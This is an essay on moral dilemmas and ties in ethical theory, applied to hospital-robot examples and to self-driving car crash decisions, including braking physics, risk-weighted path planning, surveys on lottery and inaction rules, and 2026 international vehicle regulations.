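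An obvious objection is that this describes a better morality, not a better account of the morality we have. A fairer tax law might be desirable, but that doesn't make it the law. Sayre-McCord replies that morality differs from law here, because discovering that one set of principles is morally better than another is evidence that the better set contains the true principles of morality. His reply is persuasive about blame, since it is hard to believe that people are morally to blame for what they couldn't avoid. It is less clear that his reply removes other people's claims, because the patients who were promised a quiet night could still complain if the hospital kept its promise to the surgeon. Under the counterpart, however, the hospital can owe them an apology without having done wrong.

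Greenspan (1983) takes a position between these. Marcus described a doctor who can treat only one of two patients equally in need, and held that he ought to save each of them. Greenspan thinks he may well have an obligation to each patient, in the sense of a commitment he can't fully honour. But if the reasons are equally strong, she says, he gets no particular recommendation from the moral code, rather than two conflicting ones.

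### When a theory gives no answer

Greenspan's doctor gets no advice, and neither does an agent whose theory leaves two options unranked. The same lack of advice can have different causes, as in these versions of the hospital case:

| Cause | The hospital's position | What the robot or hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | It has a rule about noise that nobody has told the robot | Follow the rule |
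| Incomparable values | It has no view on how much speed is worth a night's sleep | Use one route or the other |
| Conflicting duties | It has promised both speed and quiet, and neither promise overrides the other | Keep both promises, if dilemmas are possible |

In each case, a program that compares the total value of the two routes may give no ranking. Someone has to find out why before calling the choice a dilemma. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* discusses rival explanations of hard comparisons, all of which concern how good the options are. Whichever is right, a person torn between skiing and the beach isn't required to take either holiday.

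A theory can also produce a dilemma while giving clear instructions. Sayre-McCord imagines one whose only rule is always to keep your promises. Someone who has made incompatible promises then has two definite instructions and can't follow both. Similarly, if a hospital robot has absolute orders to arrive within five minutes and never to pass a ward at night, every route may be forbidden. This has the form of a prohibition dilemma, but the designers may simply have written rules for ordinary nights and forgotten the exceptions. In *Practical Guilt* (1995), Greenspan suggests that human dilemmas may have a related source, because a society needs moral rules simple enough to teach. Programming an order into the robot doesn't make it a moral duty, so the designers still have to ask what the hospital owes to whom. Designers of self-driving cars face the same question about unavoidable crashes.

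It also matters whether the conflict is between beliefs or between duties. Moss compared an agent with a range of probabilities to someone in a moral dilemma. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams thought that rationality requires us to regard conflicts between beliefs, but not ethical conflicts, as ultimately removable. The robot should expect that enough information about corridor A would settle which committee members were closer to the truth, whereas Sophie might never learn anything that shows one of her children had a weaker claim.

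Some philosophers think incomparability can be enough to create a moral dilemma when the stakes are high. Thomas Nagel argued that moral value has several sources, such as utility and justice, that we can't always compare. He suggested that a dilemma might arise if torturing a terrorist were the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city. If the reasons for and against torture have no common measure, it seems that neither can override the other, so both still bind us.

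This argument works only if both considerations were requirements to begin with. Incomparability can explain why neither of two requirements overrides the other, but it can't turn a reason into a requirement. High stakes can't either. The doctor's two patients may both die without treatment, yet most people would say he acts rightly by treating one of them. The disjunctive reply also doesn't depend on exact equality, because Sayre-McCord's fairer theory is compatible with incomparable values and can still require only that the agent do one act or the other.

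Lisa Tessman gives a stronger version of the opposing view. She argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable because violating them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. On this view, saving one child doesn't make up for losing the other, so Sophie's duty to the lost child remains. The dilemma comes from the nature of the duty and doesn't require the two losses to be incomparable. Tessman is probably right that nothing makes up for the loss, but an opponent can agree and still say that the guard, not Sophie, wronged the child.

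In *Idealizing Morality*, Tessman warns that theories that only identify the best available act can hide unavoidable moral failure. One can take this warning seriously without accepting that the failure is wrongdoing. Marcus thought that a moral code should also direct people to avoid situations where their duties conflict. Whether or not the hospital did wrong by waking the ward, it can apologise to the patients and, in future, send the surgeon's supplies before they go to sleep.

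## Crash decisions by self-driving cars

Discussions of moral dilemmas for machines often use the example of a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash. Patrick Lin imagines a car that can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, swerve right and kill an eighty-year-old woman, or keep going and kill both. The deaths in his example are certain, but a real car can only estimate where people are, how they will move and how well its tyres will grip. If one manoeuvre comes out best on those estimates, the car faces neither a dilemma nor a tie.

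### The case for braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that one manoeuvre does come out best when no other vehicle is part of the crash. In her version of the problem, the car's brakes work but it is too close to stop. It will hit one thing if it brakes in a straight line and another if it swerves while braking. She argues as follows:

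1. The danger comes mainly from the car's speed, so the car should lose as much speed as it can before the impact.
2. Braking and steering both use the grip between the tyres and the road, and there is only so much of it.
3. A car that swerves therefore has less grip left for braking. Either it hits something at a higher speed, or it exceeds the limit and skids.
4. A skidding car is harder for other people to avoid, and it may spin and strike something with its side.
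5. The car can't learn enough about the people around it to show that hitting someone else would make up for these risks.
6. So no manoeuvre is clearly better than full braking in a straight line, or even as good.

Davnall cites figures for both kinds of risk. A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. A driver in a 30 mph impact has a 3% risk of death if the car hits head-on and a 25% risk if something strikes the driver's side. At 40 mph, the risks are 17% and 85%.

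A simple calculation shows how much a swerve can cost. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its tyres can slow it by at most 8 m/s², and a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. With full braking, it hits the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times 8\times 20}\approx 8.9\text{ m/s}$$

or 32 km/h. Now suppose it swerves, using 4.8 m/s² of its grip to turn. The two forces act at right angles, so their squares can add up to no more than $8^2$, which leaves 6.4 m/s² for braking. If someone else is 20 metres along the new path, the car hits that person at 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

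Impact speed can matter more than the number of people in the way. If the risk of death rises fivefold between 30 and 50 km/h, by the same percentage with each km/h, the extra 11 km/h from swerving multiplies it by about 2.4. Braking into two people would then cause fewer deaths on average than swerving into one. With three people ahead, swerving would cause fewer, provided that the car didn't skid and had counted the people correctly.

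Davnall doubts that a self-driving car could correctly count the people at risk. A car's sensors view a crowd from the side, so they may detect two people on the pavement but miss others standing behind them. They also can't detect how frail people are, and a group of athletic adults may survive an impact that would kill one old person. People also move, so children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. Access to databases and street cameras would help with some of this, but every car would have to collect personal information about everyone nearby at all times.

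Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, object that the obstacles may not be equally far away. In the example, if the second person were 30 metres along the new path, the swerving car would hit that person at 4 m/s. Swerving leads to a slower impact whenever that distance is more than 25 metres. A car can measure distances much better than it can judge ages, so Davnall's point about missing information is weaker here. She could still appeal to the risk of a skid, but that risk would have to outweigh a large reduction in impact speed. Her argument is better support for braking as the normal rule than for her claim that braking is always best.

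Davnall limits the argument to cases involving one vehicle because a car's braking does little to reduce another vehicle's momentum. If a truck drifts into the car's lane, the car may do better to mount a low kerb and then stop, depending on the kerb, the width of the street and who is on the pavement. If a loose tarpaulin blows in front of the car while a truck follows close behind, gentle braking would be best, but the car would have to recognise the tarpaulin. Davnall thinks a policy of emergency stops is still worth considering in such cases, but she doesn't claim to have shown that it is best.

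### What imaginary crashes can still show

In a trolley case, named after Philippa Foot's story of a runaway tram, the car must choose between two actions with known consequences for people whose interests conflict. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) answers four arguments that such cases are irrelevant to car design.

Johannes Himmelreich argues that crash dilemmas won't happen, because a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face one, and a fast car is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but thinks the cases are still relevant. Simplified crashes can show which features of an act matter, just as the ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and the car could save the crowd only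 by accelerating into him, which would kill him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake instead, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

Critics also say that trolley cases leave out too much, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that these considerations don't make the ones in trolley cases irrelevant. The most important omission is risk, since the outcomes of a real car's choices are uncertain. Keeling answers that nobody can calculate an expected utility without first deciding what has utility, and that trolley cases help with that decision.

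Davnall rejects this way of dividing the problem. She borrows Barbara Fried's example of a city considering whether to build a stadium. The city is deciding how much to spend on safety, not how much sport is worth a builder's life, so its question is about risk from the start. Keeling's division works well if the value of a risky act depends only on how good its outcomes are and how likely each one is, but less well if people also have a claim to a fair share of the risk. If a car tosses a coin to decide which of two people to hit, one of them suffers either way, but both had the same chance of being hit. Keeling could count that equal chance as part of the outcome, because he defines outcomes broadly, but he can't work out how much it is worth from a story in which every result is certain.

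The third argument is that trolley cases lend themselves to explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks. Keeling accepts that this rules out programs that would take a list of victims and calculate whom to hit, partly because a car won't know how many people there are. But a principle can explain why an act is right without being the procedure the car follows, and engineers and philosophers could use it to judge a design. For example, Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm allows killing one person in the same event that saves a larger number, but not killing someone merely as a means of saving others.

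Finally, Himmelreich argues that because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise rather than a moral theory. Keeling agrees that a design needs broad acceptance, but argues that this is not enough because a society could accept an immoral rule. Most people accept laws against theft and murder, which also rest partly on moral arguments.

Keeling's replies are compatible with most of what Davnall says about driving. A designer can program the car to brake in a straight line and still need moral principles to decide whether that is a good policy, especially when a second vehicle makes it less clear that braking is the best choice.

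### Planning by the distribution of risk

Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a car is always distributing risk. When it drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving towards the truck puts its own passengers in more danger. Their planner therefore scores every possible path in the same way, whether or not a crash is likely.

For each road user $i$, the risk is $R_i=p_iH_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision and $H_i$ is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. The program estimates harm from facts such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. It then adds up three costs and takes the path with the lowest total:

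$$J=w_B\sum_i R_i\;+\;w_E\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|\;+\;w_M\max_i H_i$$

The first term is the total risk, the second is how unequally the path distributes it, and the third is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A further factor gives less weight to risks further ahead in time. The designers set the weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the terms because each gives bad results by itself. Minimising total risk takes no account of who bears it. Using only the equality term, a car would choose two certain deaths over a 1% chance that one person suffers a harm of 0.01. Using only the last term, it would choose a certain harm of 0.99 to everyone in a crowd over a 1% chance that one person suffers a harm of 1.

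To see how ties can arise, suppose an empty car is heading towards two pedestrians and any collision would do harm of 0.5. The car can try to pass between them, with a 12% chance of hitting each. It can also keep to the left or right, with a 20% chance of hitting the pedestrian on that side and no chance of hitting the other.

| | Risk to left pedestrian | Risk to right pedestrian | Total risk | Inequality | Greatest harm |
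|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Let $w_B$ be 1. The greatest harm is the same on every path, so it doesn't affect the choice. The middle path then scores 0.12 and each side path scores $0.10+0.10w_E$, where lower is better. The car should take the middle path if $w_E$ is above 0.2 and a side path if it is below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, all three paths tie.

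If the designers can say only that $w_E$ should be between 0.1 and 0.3, the middle path and the side paths are unranked. Better sensors wouldn't help, which makes this like the hospital's choice between speed and sleep. Reducing the middle path's risks slightly, to 0.059 each, would still leave the paths unranked. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to future research.

The left and right paths tie whatever the weights are. In practice, measurement noise will usually make one score slightly lower, so the car may effectively choose at random even though nobody designed it to. If the scores do come out equal, something outside the formula has to determine the choice.

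Geisslinger and colleagues describe a similar tie in the original trolley case, where the car must kill either one person or five. The first term, total risk, is 1 or 5, so giving it any weight favours killing one. They calculate that the other two terms are the same for both options, and say that without the first term "only a random generator" could decide. A fixed order of options would also work. Their tie also depends on leaving out the people in the car. If the calculation includes one passenger who is in no danger, the inequality is 6 when one person dies and 10 when five do, which breaks the tie.

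Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, add two rules. The car must avoid any path above a maximum acceptable risk if it has an alternative, and if it has none, it chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time. It also gives somewhat less weight to the risk to a person who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. If the left pedestrian had stepped out illegally, this would break the tie in favour of the left path. The planner needs a number for how much less that person's safety should count, and choosing it is a moral question.

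The scores also depend on whose estimates the car uses. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the earlier planner for using only the car's own view of the risk. A car may calculate that it can safely overtake through a driver's blind spot, but the driver doesn't know that. They simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that also estimates how predictable the car is to others. Compared with a planner that considered only the car's own risk, it increased the risk to the car by 7.5–8.7% and reduced the risk to others by 8.4–22.3%. These figures may be different on real roads, because the other simulated vehicles didn't react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about it.

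### Lottery, inaction or a fixed order

If the left and right paths tie, the designers need a tie-breaking rule, and the outcome matters greatly to the people involved. Researchers have run several experiments asking members of the public which rule they would accept.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, studied attitudes to lotteries with 935 participants in Germany and the United States. In one experiment, German students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then decided whether one other person or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose with equal probability. Of the 52 students who faced a hypothetical choice, 34.6% used the lottery. Of the 50 who decided with real money at stake, 46% used it and 48% took the money from the one person. Another 72 students rated how moral each decision was, and half of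 them gave the most points to the lottery.

American participants then read about a car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 people, 67.6% chose to kill one and 30.6% chose a lottery. Another 372 read about two patients who needed the same specialist. One was 50 years old and had a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 and had an 85% chance. In this group, 51.1% chose a lottery.

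Many people evidently find lotteries acceptable, but the choice between killing one pedestrian and killing two isn't a tie by the usual measure, the number of deaths. A fair lottery leads to 1.5 deaths on average, so the people who chose it were refusing to decide by numbers. The two patients are closer to an unranked pair, because one is younger and the other is more likely to survive. The lottery was most popular in that case, but the case also differed in other ways, such as being set during the Covid-19 pandemic.

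None of these participants could choose to have the machine do nothing. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) added that option in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They distinguish impartiality, which only means ignoring personal characteristics, from the rule that decides what the car does. They asked 102 participants about a car with faulty brakes that would hit one of two people. The pairs were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each participant faced each pair three times and could always choose which person the car should hit. The third option varied between staying on course, choosing at random and alternating between the two kinds of victim.

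Overall, participants took the impartial option 68.08% of the time. They took it in 76.14% of cases when it meant staying on course, 66.99% when it meant choosing at random and 61.11% when it meant alternating. The share varied even more with how the pair differed. It was 89.54% for gender and 73.53% for social status, but only 41.17% for age, since most people wanted to save the child. Paulo and colleagues conclude that staying on course is the most attractive rule, but they never asked participants to choose directly between that and choosing at random, and the sample was small.

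People may like inaction because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. That reason is weaker for a car because, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, a car has no preset course like a trolley's and has to compute whichever path it takes. But staying in lane with working brakes amounts to Davnall's emergency stop, which other people can predict. The vignettes leave out this practical advantage. The drawback of staying in lane is that the car always heads toward the person in front of it, whereas a lottery would give both people the same chance of being avoided.

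Inaction can also be plainly worse than the alternatives. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that can stay on course and kill a mother and her child, or swerve and kill only the mother or only the child. A lottery over all three options might select staying on course, so they suggest first excluding that option because it kills more people, and then drawing between the other two.

Like a lottery, a fixed order such as "always swerve right" ignores personal characteristics, and it is easier to check. But in a country where cars drive on the right, it would always send the car towards the pavement, so the pedestrians on it would bear all the risk. A fixed priority for children would match what most participants wanted in the age cases, but it would not be impartial, and the car would have to judge ages reliably.

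### One design for thousands of crashes

In an essay for the London School of Economics, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that designers of self-driving cars are choosing how a large number of cars will act in hundreds or thousands of similar cases, rather than what one car will do once. A choice that looks reasonable for a single driver may look quite different at that scale.

Thoma's example is a rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. Thoma thinks it could be reasonable to choose the certain rescue in a single case, even though the other saves 1.5 people on average. But if a designer must set one policy for 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the riskier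 one saves 150 on average. The riskier policy has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

This supports the usual practice of building machines to maximise expected value. Thoma doesn't think it settles the matter, because a machine may instead be acting for its user, who may reasonably want to avoid risk. The calculation also depends on the cases being independent. If a shared software fault could make all 100 risky rescues fail together, the designer would again face something like the single choice.

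Shared faults also matter when options are tied. Suppose 1,000 cars each face the choice between the two pedestrians, and their sensors all miss something that adds 0.01 to the risk on one side. If every car goes left, the total risk rises by 10 if the hidden danger is on the left and doesn't rise if it is on the right. If each car tosses its own coin, the total rises by about 5 in either case. Tossing coins doesn't lower the average risk if the danger is equally likely to be on either side, but it limits the harm a single mistaken assumption can cause across the fleet.

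Small differences in ordinary driving also add up. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that everyday design decisions, such as how closely to follow another vehicle and how to pass a cyclist, matter more than occasional dilemmas because they distribute risk all the time.

### What regulators had adopted by 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding regulation. National law may take longer to change. For instance, Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

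The framework centers on a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also have a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after release. A draft guidance document covers critical situations and failures as well as normal driving.

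These duties concern how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. They don't by themselves determine whom a car should protect when every path leads to a collision, so a manufacturer would still have to choose between rules such as straight-line braking and risk distribution, and defend its choice.

A German government commission addressed that choice more directly in its 2017 ethics guidelines. It put human life before property and opposed crash algorithms that select victims by personal attributes. As Geisslinger and colleagues explain, it also rejected sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims, but allowed designs that reduce the probable number of victims before anyone knows who they will be. Designers who set a rule for a whole fleet seem to be in that position, since they can't know who will be in the road.
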